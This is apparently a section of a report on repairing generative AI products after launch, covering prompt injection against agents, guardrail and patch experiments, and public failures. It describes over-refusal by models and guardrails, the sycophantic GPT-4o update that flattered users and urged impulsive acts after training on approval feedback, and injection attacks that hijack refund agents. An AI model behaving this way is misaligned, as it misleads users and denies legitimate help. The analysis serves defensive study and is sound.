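The second argument against leaving security until after launch is that nobody can say a flaw in a model's behaviour has been fixed for good, as they can with a flaw in ordinary software. Mozilla used Anthropic's model Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. According to *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), Mozilla fixed them and attackers can never use them again. A model's behaviour, however, comes from its weights as a whole, so there is no faulty line to rewrite. The provider has to train the model further, which may leave some of the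 flaw in place and disturb behaviour that was fine before.

Rescorla gives two reasons to expect undesirable content to persist. Targeted tuning is difficult, and pushing a model towards certain answers can have bad effects elsewhere. For example, a shop that trains its assistant to decline homework questions might find that the assistant also declines to work out how many shelves fit into an alcove.

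More training doesn't always reduce even the fault it targets. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training agents on more prompt injection attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

Providers routinely modify their models' behaviour, so *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, by von Hippel and Miyazono, goes too far in calling the goals of AI systems "both unknowable and unmodifiable" at present. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such change to the agent in its Atlas browser. A language model used as an automated attacker found a new class of attack. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against it, strengthened the safeguards around the agent and sent the new version to all users.

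This reached users the way a patch does, but OpenAI does not claim that it removed the flaw. The company expects prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully "solved".

The argument from weights is much stronger for security than for ordinary errors. Suppose an assistant gives an unacceptable answer in one conversation in 10,000. At 100,000 conversations a month, a repair that cuts the rate tenfold reduces the bad answers from about ten a month to one. This is a real improvement for honest customers, but an attacker looks for the remaining failure on purpose and can repeat it after finding it.

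It also applies only to faults in the model. If the assistant quotes an old returns period because the software retrieved an outdated page, staff can fix the fault completely by replacing the page, just as developers can fix a bug in Firefox.

### No complete specification

A programmer can specify that a database search must return every matching record and no others, but no similar rule covers everything a shop's AI assistant might say about sofas. Rescorla notes that many questions have no single correct answer, which makes it hard to tell whether a system is answering correctly. Without a definition of a correct answer, nobody can prove that a repair has produced one.

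The difficulty is greatest with the bear. A child may ask it whether her dead grandmother can still hear her. Parents would disagree about the right reply, and some would say a toy shouldn't answer at all. Schneier and Raghavan add that people judge what is appropriate partly by who is asking and in what setting, and that cultural norms keep changing. Testing the bear against a fixed list of approved answers would miss much of this.

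But few ordinary programs have a complete specification either, and a partial one can prevent a lot of harm. Von Hippel and Miyazono distinguish free text from two kinds of output that a program can check: structured output, which fills in named fields like those on a form, and tool calls, such as an order lookup. A developer can specify exactly that a database tool never deletes anything, or that a weather tool makes at most 100 queries a second, and enforce the rule outside the model.

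Maitai, a company that hosts models for other firms, said that 21.2 percent of its customers' requests involved structured output and 32.7 percent involved tool calls, with little overlap. On those figures, about half the requests had a part that a program could check, though Maitai's customers may not be typical.

A rule checks only the conditions written into it. A $40 refund for a chair can have the right format and a permitted amount and still go to someone who never returned the chair. The payment software can catch this only if it also checks the warehouse's record of returns.

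### Answers already given

The fourth argument is that a repair after launch always comes too late for somebody, because nobody can take back an answer once a customer has acted on it.

This is true, but it is also true of other software. A patch cannot retrieve records that a thief has copied from a database. However, a vendor can sometimes patch a vulnerability before anyone exploits it, while every output failure has already reached a user. The argument is therefore about how much harm builds up before the repair, and it leaves open whether the repair works. In the release-timing model of Arora and colleagues, such harm would be one of the costs a vendor weighs against earlier sales. That is a poor way to treat an injury to a child, though it is reasonable for minor errors such as a wrong delivery date.

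Harm is also easier to undo in some products than in others. If the shop keeps records of conversations, it can write to everyone who received the wrong returns period and honour what the assistant promised. It may recover some mistaken refunds, but it can do little for a customer whose wardrobe has already fallen over.

### The case for adding security later

Grossman thinks people who call for security from the start overestimate what anyone can know that early. Even long-established encryption algorithms have turned out to have flaws years after formal approval. He argues that the useful information comes after deployment, from research, incident response and actual breaches. Budgets are also limited, so money spent on a theoretical risk cannot go to one that is causing losses.

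He would concentrate spending wherever an AI system can take action, reach sensitive data or trigger other systems. He would have deployers restrict those paths tightly, watch them closely and respond quickly to what they learn. He compares this to bank robbery, which banks dealt with by making it not worth the risk rather than by turning every branch into a fortress.

Grossman is right that some protection has to come late, but prompt injection is a poor example of an unforeseeable attack. Simon Willison named it in September 2022. A deployer that launches an agent in 2026 without considering it has ignored a well-known risk.

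His priorities also fit some products badly. He calls everything outside those paths "noise until proven otherwise", but the talking bear's words can frighten a child or put one in danger even if it has no tools and no access to sensitive records.

A better reason for confidence in late repairs is that the owner of a hosted product can change it for every user at once. Venture in Security's example in warning about late security was DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Changing DNS would require all its providers to agree and act together, whereas the sole owner of a shop assistant can change it without anyone else's agreement.

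Another example from the same essay is closer to a hosted product. Customers of Amazon's storage service kept accidentally leaving confidential files open to the internet, and Amazon took many years to add private default settings. Data leaked in the meantime. Amazon could correct the defaults centrally, but central control only makes a quick fix possible and doesn't give the owner a reason to hurry.

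Grossman and Schneier largely agree on where to put the effort. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) assume that some malicious text will get through and want developers to restrict what an agent may do afterwards. Rescorla describes the same approach as current best practice. But Schneier and Raghavan treat integrity as a choice of architecture rather than something a developer adds. They wrote that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. A reader replied beneath their essay that shops and hospitals are fairly reliable although they depend on fallible people. The objection is reasonable, provided that something other than the model enforces the limits on the agent.

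### A shop assistant, a refund agent and a toy

Repair after launch suits the shop assistant best. It reads a public catalogue, so hidden instructions in a supplier's document could make it say something foolish but could not make it spend money. Staff can correct the prompt or the documents within hours, and every customer gets the new version. But the assistant also tracks orders, so from launch the shop's software must release only the logged-in customer's orders, whatever the model requests. The shop should also have approved advice on wall fixings ready at launch, because it already knows that tall furniture can fall.

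The refund agent is more exposed. David C advises developers to imagine giving an attacker direct access to each of the agent's tools, since a successful injection could have the same effect. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more permissions than a person while it processes that person's text. An agent reading a customer's message could then request a refund on that customer's order but could not approve one.

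Many shops will want the agent to approve small refunds by itself. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, as summarized in *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, rates each tool as low, medium or high risk, depending on whether its effects are reversible, how much access it has and how much money is involved. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* adds that the agent should pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a person.

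Suppose the payment software limits the agent to $50 per refund and $1,000 a day in total. If someone gains complete control of the model and the shop takes three days to notice, the loss is at most $3,000. A programmer could add those limits in an afternoon after launch, so the arguments about streams of text and weights do not rule out a late repair here. Setting the limits before launch is better because one successful attack without them could cost the shop far more.

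The toy bear is the hardest case to secure, although it can do the least. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) distinguishes hosted applications, which their owners can update quickly, from connected appliances that rarely get updates or can't easily be modified. It recommends wrapping these appliances in restrictive layers that are kept up to date. Its examples are fridges and thermostats, but the same reasoning applies to toys.

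The maker of a talking toy bear can change the model, add a guardrail or switch off conversation in every bear at once if the bears send each question to its server, but not if the model runs inside bears that never connect to the internet. The maker has to choose between these designs before it sells any bears. Using a server creates a separate problem because the server receives recordings of children. Withdrawing a toy from sale does not by itself change the ones children already have.

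Schneier and Raghavan suggest that a restaurant should train its ordering system narrowly on food orders and have it pass everything else to a manager. The bear has no manager to pass requests to, but it could instead play a recorded story or tell the child to ask a grown-up.

### What to settle first and what to tune later

These cases suggest that, as a rough rule, the deployer should design the architecture before launch to limit how much damage a wrong output can do. As it learns what people ask, it can adjust the protections that affect how often wrong or annoying outputs occur.

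| Protection | When to settle it | Shop assistant | Refund agent | Talking bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Before launch | Reads the catalogue and changes nothing | Refunds up to a fixed limit | Speaks, but sends no messages |
| Data access | Before launch | Orders of the logged-in customer | That customer's orders and returns | No family contacts or photographs |
| Scope | Before launch | Furniture and orders | Returned goods | Stories and games for one age group |
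| Tone | Adjust in use | Length and formality | Wording of refusals | Speed and vocabulary |
| Topics | Adjust in use | Whether to discuss paint colours | Which complaints go to staff | Which new stories to add |
| Thresholds | Adjust in use | How readily to block a question | When repeated claims look suspicious | When to fall back on a recorded story |

Scope is the job the product does and the people it serves, while topics are the smaller decisions within that job.

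Some tuning, such as setting a classifier's blocking threshold, has to wait for real users. A relevance classifier scores how off-topic each question is, and the deployer chooses the score at which to block it. Suppose 1,000 of the assistant's 100,000 monthly conversations are off-topic. A strict setting might block 950 of them and 2,000 legitimate conversations, while a looser one might block 700 of them and 200 legitimate conversations. These numbers are invented, and the shop can't know its own until customers arrive. It would probably choose the looser setting, because turning away 2,000 customers is worse for business than answering some homework questions.

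The toy maker should choose the strict setting and relax it gradually. If the setting is too strict, the bear bores the child for a few weeks, and the maker can correct that later with little harm done.

The division is weakest when the scope depends on a setting. Gap had decided what its shopping assistant was for, but according to Sierra, a misconfigured guardrail let the assistant go outside that scope. A refund limit in the payment software is more reliable because the model cannot bypass it.

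No comparable limit exists for a product whose words are the danger. The toy maker can narrow the bear's topics or, in the extreme case, replace generated speech with recordings. David C similarly advises that a language model may not be a good fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining security risk.

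## Experiments on adding protection to a finished model

A company can change a released product's output in four ways: edit the system prompt, add a small learned component to the model, train the model further, or leave the model alone and add a classifier that checks inputs or outputs. Researchers have tried all four on finished models, so their results are the most direct evidence on whether anyone can repair a generative product as cheaply and quickly as earlier software.

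Suppose the furniture shop finds that its assistant writes school essays on request. The table shows what each repair would involve. The computing times come from one experiment on a small model, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Repair | What changes | Time needed | What else it may disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | The text in front of every conversation | Minutes to write, hours to test | How well the model follows its other instructions |
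| Add a learned component | A few extra numbers that the model processes with each input | About two hours of computing, plus preparation | General knowledge and earlier repairs |
| Retrain the model | The weights | About a day of computing for a small model | Any behaviour, plus prompts and guardrails tuned to the old model |
| Add a classifier | The software around the model | Hours for a ready-made one, days or weeks for a new one | Legitimate questions that it blocks by mistake |

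Because the shop rents its model, it would usually need the provider's help to retrain it or insert a learned component.

### Editing the system prompt

Adding an instruction to the system prompt can make a model's responses much safer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests whether models notice harm that becomes apparent only when they combine several pieces of information. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 responded safely 20 percent of the time. When the researchers added a system prompt asking it to consider the potential harm first, the figure rose to 76 percent. The effect on legitimate requests varied by model.

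Prompts usually don't remove a fault completely. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines unintended habits that training left in Anthropic's Claude models. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made these habits much rarer but did not eliminate them.

Each new instruction can also make a model less likely to follow the existing ones. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks, one of which was writing product descriptions for an online shop. Models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in the prompt, GPT-4o met each one 85.0 percent of the time on average, and the smaller Llama 3.3 did so 79.7 percent of the time. If GPT-4o's misses were independent, which they probably aren't, only about 5 percent of its answers would meet all 19. Newer models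 may handle long prompts better, but a shop that adds an instruction after every complaint may still make its earlier instructions less effective.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that models also frequently failed to follow their system prompts when nothing later in the conversation conflicted with them. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) reviews published claims about system prompts and counts 84 about whether their effects are stable, of which 72 were critical. The count includes opinions as well as findings, and researchers may be more likely to write about prompts that fail.

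### A patch made of numbers

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried to give providers something closer to an ordinary patch, a small file that customers could add to a model or remove without changing its weights.

The patch consists of 50 lists of numbers, like the ones the model uses to represent tokens, and the software places them in front of every input. They act like an instruction, but they don't have to correspond to any words, so training can adjust them freely. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023, each list has 4,096 numbers. The whole patch has about 205,000 numbers, equal to about 0.003 percent of the model's parameter count.

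Training the patch requires a second, safer model as a reference. The patched model first learns to reproduce the reference model's answers. The researchers then pair answers to the same prompt, one from the reference model and one from the original, and discard pairs without a clear difference in safety. They use the remaining pairs to adjust the patch, making the safer answer more likely relative to the other. Both stages were necessary, because imitation alone reduced toxicity only a little and training on pairs alone made the text less fluent.

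Arif and colleagues tested patches for three faults. For toxicity, they generated 25 continuations of each of a set of prompts that tend to draw abusive text, and counted a prompt as a failure if at least one continuation was toxic. For gender bias, they measured the share of generated sentences containing a gendered word such as "he" or "she". For compliance with harmful requests, they sent 320 such requests to models that they had first made too compliant, and used a separate classifier to judge the answers. They compared each patched model with the original, with the original plus a one-line instruction such as "Generate safe responses", and with the safer reference model.

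| Fault and model | Original | One-line instruction | Patch | Safer reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text, Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxic text, Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic text, Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Gendered words, Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Gendered words, Vicuna-7B | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Gendered words, Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
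| Harmful answers, Gemma2-9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

The patch outperformed the instruction every time, usually by a wide margin. Training it for Llama-2 took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about 96 processor-hours for the safer reference model. The patch file is 4.71 megabytes, while the full model is 13 gigabytes. But the patch has to learn from a safer model, so it saves training time only if a suitable one already exists. That model can come from a different family, since patches for Llama-2 worked at least as well when the examples came from Aya-23 or Llama-3.

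Arif and colleagues also compared the patch with LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable pieces throughout the model. LoRA reduced toxicity by 73 percent and the patch by 69 percent. However, LoRA needed about 200 times as many extra parameters and slowed the model's responses by 24 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the patch.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The patched Llama-2 failed on 12.5 percent of toxicity prompts with 25 continuations each, but on 18.3 percent in another test with only five, even though fewer continuations should produce fewer failures. In a later experiment on combining patches, again with 25 continuations, the failure rate with the toxicity patch alone was 43 percent. That is still far below the original model's rate, so the patch clearly reduces failures.

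The bias results may partly reflect bland writing. The patched Vicuna-7B continued both "My friend likes gray color, and" and "My friend likes collecting, and" with almost the same passage about someone "very social and outgoing". A model can avoid gendered words that way without becoming fairer. In Vicuna-13B, the patch removed the gendered words, but a measure of the model's underlying preference between male and female words fell only from 0.45 to 0.43.

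More seriously, Arif and colleagues did not test whether the patched models also refused harmless requests. A model that refused everything would also score a perfect 0 percent on the harmful requests.

After the toxicity patch, Llama-2's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge covering 57 subjects, fell from 45.7 to 45.1 percent, and Llama-3's fell from 66.0 to 65.9 percent. Aya-23's score fell further, from 49.4 to 44.0 percent, and its score in computer security fell from 66 to 52 percent.

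Another difference from ordinary software is that fixing a second fault can weaken the fix for the first. The researchers trained the toxicity patch further to reduce gender bias, mixing in examples from the first task to preserve what it had learned. The toxicity failure rate still rose from 43 to 58 percent, then to 85 percent after a third round of training, on harmful requests. Averaging the separate toxicity and bias patches into one brought the rate back to 100 percent.

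The models had 7 to 13 billion parameters and were old by late 2025. Today's leading models are much more capable and start with more safety training, so they may respond differently. The method also requires inserting numbers directly into the model's input, while an ordinary programming interface accepts only text or images. The toy maker could do this with an open-weight model on its own server, but the furniture shop could not do it with a rented model.

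### What retraining and updates break

Several studies measure how often a new version of a model loses good behaviour. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study "negative flips", answers that were right before an update and wrong after it. They define

negative flip rate = (answers right before and wrong after) ÷ (answers right before).

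Suppose the shop's assistant answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and a new model answers 930 correctly. The new model is better on average, but suppose it gets 70 new questions right and 40 of the original 900 wrong, which could include questions about fixing wardrobes to walls. The negative flip rate is then 40 ÷ 900, or 4.4 percent.

Sheng and Lu studied negative flips, in which an updated model fails at something its predecessor got right. In one case, the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and its successor chose the howler monkey. On a set of short programming tasks, the older models solved between 121 and 296, and their successors failed on 17 to 40 of those. The researchers looked for a signal that would predict negative flips, such as the new model's low confidence in an answer, but no signal worked best for every kind of task and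 every update. All the models were open-weight and fairly small.

Updates particularly affect behaviour that a deployer relies on but has not specified in the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most results stayed stable or improved, but 22.9 percent got worse. Large declines were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt did not mention. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 14 percent less likely than the May version to mention customer support information. Writing every such requirement into the prompt would help, but the longer prompt would make the model follow the other instructions less reliably.

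A deployer that dislikes an update may be able to return to the earlier version (a rollback), but this can also lose good answers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measures how well models judge whether a document answers a search query. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8 percent of the newer model's. A rollback may still be right if the update's new errors include dangerous ones, and the deployer already knows the old version's faults.

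Changing only the weights responsible for a fault may not avoid these problems. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) tests several ways of making such small edits to models that write programs. After many successive edits, most methods left the models almost unable to do the edited tasks, and performance on unrelated tasks also fell. One model stopped producing usable output.

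Updating a model can also disrupt a guardrail that nobody has changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies guardrails that score each prompt using the model's internal numbers. The deployer sets a threshold so that the guardrail flags 1 percent of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim then replaced the model with a newer version without changing the guardrail or its threshold.

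In 10 of 18 tests, the guardrail then flagged at least twice as many harmless prompts as before. In one test, it flagged at most half as many. In the worst case, the rate of false alarms rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. If the shop had 99,000 harmless conversations a month, the number wrongly flagged would rise from about 1,000 to almost 15,000.

A common accuracy check would have missed this problem. It measures only whether harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, and they did so almost exactly as reliably as before. But if an update adds two points to every score, the order stays the same while many harmless prompts cross the threshold. Once someone notices, the deployer can easily fix this by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. Doing so restored the intended false-alarm rate in all nine tests in the first part of the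 study. A guardrail that reads only the text would not have this problem.

### Detecting off-topic questions

For the shop's essay problem, a classifier has an advantage over the other repairs because it can reject essay requests without changing how the model talks about furniture. But a company building a classifier before launch has no questions from real users to train it on.

In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) of Singapore's Government Technology Agency used GPT-4o to generate training data for two small classifiers. GPT-4o wrote system prompts for imaginary products and, for each prompt, some questions within the product's scope and some outside it. For example, a request for a Python program is off-topic for an assistant that explains health policy. GPT-4o produced more than two million pairs of prompts and questions,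 and the team trained the classifiers on part of this set.

Each classifier reads both the system prompt and the user's question and estimates the probability that the question is off-topic, so the same classifier can work for many products. If the shop starts selling garden tools, it can add them to its system prompt without training a new classifier.

Chua and colleagues tested their better classifier on 17,201 held-out pairs. It caught 99 percent of off-topic questions (its recall), and 99 percent of its flags were correct (its precision). Telling GPT-4o to refuse off-topic questions did nearly as well, with 97 percent recall and 94 percent precision. A much simpler method, which measured how similar in meaning the question and system prompt were, caught only 42 percent of off-topic questions.

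These scores are high partly because GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test questions. The classifiers also did well on questions written by other companies' models, but real customers make spelling mistakes, change the subject and refer to things they wrote earlier. The tests were mostly in English and covered single questions, not long conversations. The agency has used the detector internally since September 2024, usually with a blocking threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, but Chua and colleagues give no error rates from that use.

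*Fence* (2026) describes a later system that generates training data from a single product's definition of its topic and rules of behaviour. For example, a bank might forbid its assistant to give financial advice. Small classifiers trained on this data did better than a language model given simple prompts.

A guardrail on the refund agent can check its actions as well as its words. In *GuardianAgentBench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed rule-based checks between six recent models and their tools. The checks looked for missing details, skipped steps and unnecessary actions. For every model, they worked better than safety instructions in the system prompt, with a false positive rate of only 0.5 percent. But they recovered just 19.9 percent of failures. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, whose agent software was part of the test.

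### Wrongful refusals

Any protection that can refuse harmful requests can also refuse legitimate ones by mistake. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails adapted to Taiwan, reports from field experience that such false positives can substantially harm user experience and raise maintenance costs.

Guardrails differ greatly in how they balance two errors: blocking safe content and letting unsafe content through. In *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guardrail models, Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 made the first error at a much higher rate than the second. A deployer that looked only at how much unsafe content they caught would choose badly, so *Poly-Guard* (2025), a comparison of 19 guardrails, reports the false positive rate alongside recall.

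Models also refuse legitimate requests, and the measured rate depends heavily on the questions. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They refused 0.4 to 2.8 percent of the questions in XSTest, an older collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 15.2 to 45.2 percent of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder collection. Specialists can face higher refusal rates. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused 20.0 percent of legitimate requests about biological research, and three models refused more than half.

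The best figures on refusals in ordinary use come from real users' prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports refusal rates on 100,000 prompts sampled from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The open-weight model Beam refused 2.3 percent, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7 percent and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3 percent. Some of those refusals were probably correct, since the collection may still contain harmful requests.

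It also matters whether the guardrail or the model refuses a prompt, because rewriting the system prompt would probably do little to reduce the guardrail's refusals. In one test described in the study of door-in-the-face requests, the guardrail around Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4 percent of difficult but harmless prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent.

Safer models have tended to refuse more legitimate requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and wrongful refusals across 32 leading models. However, a better classifier can reduce wrongful refusals without weakening protection. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused 0.38 percent of live traffic. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham,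 Wei and colleagues, 2026) refused 0.05 percent and did better in security tests, although determined attackers still get past many guardrails.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

An accurate guardrail can still be wrong most of the time when it blocks a conversation. If, as before, 1 percent of the shop's 100,000 monthly conversations contain a failure, there are 1,000 failures and 99,000 good conversations. A detector that catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of good conversations would block 900 of the failures and 1,980 of the good conversations. About 69 percent of its 2,880 blocks would be mistakes.

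If only 0.1 percent of 100,000 conversations contain a failure, the same detector stops 90 of the 100 failures and blocks 1,998 good conversations. Almost 96 percent of its blocks are mistakes, and the shop turns away about 22 customers with good questions for every failure it stops.

In general, if a share *p* of conversations are failures, and the detector catches a share *r* of failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of good conversations, then

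share of blocks that are correct = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When failures are rare, *f* matters far more than *r*. Raising the catch rate from 90 to 100 percent in the second example would stop ten more failures but leave all 1,998 mistaken blocks. The shop would have to reduce *f* from 2 percent to about 0.09 percent for at least half the blocks to be correct.

The same calculation makes the Singapore classifier look worse. Its precision of 99 percent came from data in which about half the questions were off-topic, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the on-topic ones. If only 1 percent of the shop's conversations were off-topic, it would catch 990 of them but also block about 990 on-topic ones. Its precision would fall to about 50 percent, even though the classifier had not changed.

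*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict that another model is about to act unethically. The paper warns of the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare bad cases are. The researchers assumed that 8 percent of cases were bad, and counted a monitor as useful if it missed no more than a quarter of them and at least 70 percent of its warnings were correct. None of the models they tested met both requirements.

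The effect is stronger when the fault is rarer. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools for spotting false citations in scientific papers. If 2 percent of citations were false, about 24 of every 25 citations GPT-5.1 flagged as false would be genuine.

Whether a shop should accept such numbers depends on how much harm a mistaken block does. If the detector is meant to catch dangerous advice about wardrobes, and a block only transfers the customer to a member of staff, 22 needless transfers for each dangerous answer may be acceptable. If it is meant to catch homework questions, and a block ends the conversation, the shop would be better off without it. The shop also needs an estimate of *p* in live traffic, which it can get only by monitoring.

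### From test results to live products

Laboratory experiments are good at showing what caused a change. Arif and colleagues gave the same prompts to the same model with and without a patch, so they could attribute the drop in toxicity to the patch. A company that edits its prompt, changes its model and adds a filter in the week after a public failure can't easily tell which change helped. Experiments can also rank competing tools. *HALLMARK* notes that its ranking of detectors by catch rate and false alarm rate stays the same however common the fault is, although their precision changes.

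The error rates transfer much less well to other products, because they depend on what people ask. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26.05 percent of those in GPQA, a much harder exam. A homework service and a chemical company could therefore see very different rates of wrongly flagged questions with the same guardrail.

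Public benchmarks may also overstate how well guardrail models work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers ten of these models and reports a 57.2 percent drop in performance on new prompts from outside public benchmarks. The drop probably occurred because some guardrails were trained on the public prompts or very similar ones.

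A guardrail's performance also depends on the product around it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests five guardrails with retrieved documents added to the text they check. A single harmless, irrelevant document was enough to reverse some of their classifications. The shop's assistant adds catalogue pages to almost every question, so a test using only the questions would be a poor measure of a guardrail that also reads those pages.

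A deployer can close part of this gap by running a new guardrail on live traffic and recording what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues obtained their figure of 0.05 percent this way. At that rate, the shop would have about 50 flagged conversations in 100,000, few enough for one person to read in a day and sort into correct and mistaken flags. To find out what the guardrail had missed, the shop would also have to read a sample of the rest.

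## Case reports of products that failed in public and were then changed

Experiments measure how well a repair works, but not how long the faulty product stays in use before someone decides to repair it, who notices the fault, or what happens to people who have already relied on a bad answer. The best evidence on those points comes from products that failed in public. The five cases here range from an airline's chatbot in 2022 to talking toys in November 2026.

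### Air Canada's chatbot and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt used the support chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This answer was false, and it linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after the trip.

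Moffatt discovered the error by acting on the chatbot's answer. After buying two one-way tickets, Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and then exchanged emails with the airline into February. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the answer. Three days later, 89 days after the conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that records these events, gives no date for the correction.

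Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. The court in Munich later took much the same view of Google's AI Overviews.

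Rivers awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The damages should have been C$670.88, but Rivers made two C$10 arithmetic errors in the airline's favour. The money came 15 months after the bad answer, too late to undo flights that Rivers accepted Moffatt would not have taken at the last minute at full fare. The award also covered only one customer. Others may have received the same answer, decided that the refusal of a refund was their own mistake, and never complained.

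The case may not involve a generative product. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. Since the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a scripted chatbot seems more likely. That would make the slow response look worse, because staff can correct a scripted answer for everyone by editing one sentence. But Rivers' reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, so lawyers still cite the ruling in discussions of generated answers. The ruling is a small-claims decision and does not bind other courts.

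### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, expected this one to be fairly subtle, and did not announce it in advance. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

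The problem arose in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal favoured agreement. OpenAI believes it also weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company made several other changes at the same time, including to how the model used memories of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

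Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, checked it for safety and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two versions do with similar groups of people. The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some of the expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call".

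The A/B test was poor evidence on this fault because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had also just used to train the model. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice is good, and customers who enjoy a bad answer are unlikely to report it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable. The prompt change came about three days after the release began, and the rollback was complete about five days after.

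This is the simplest repair of the five, since OpenAI still had the older model and knew how it behaved. It did not have to find the responsible weights or even fully understand the fault. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, after it had restored the old model, the company explained that several changes had interacted to cause the fault.

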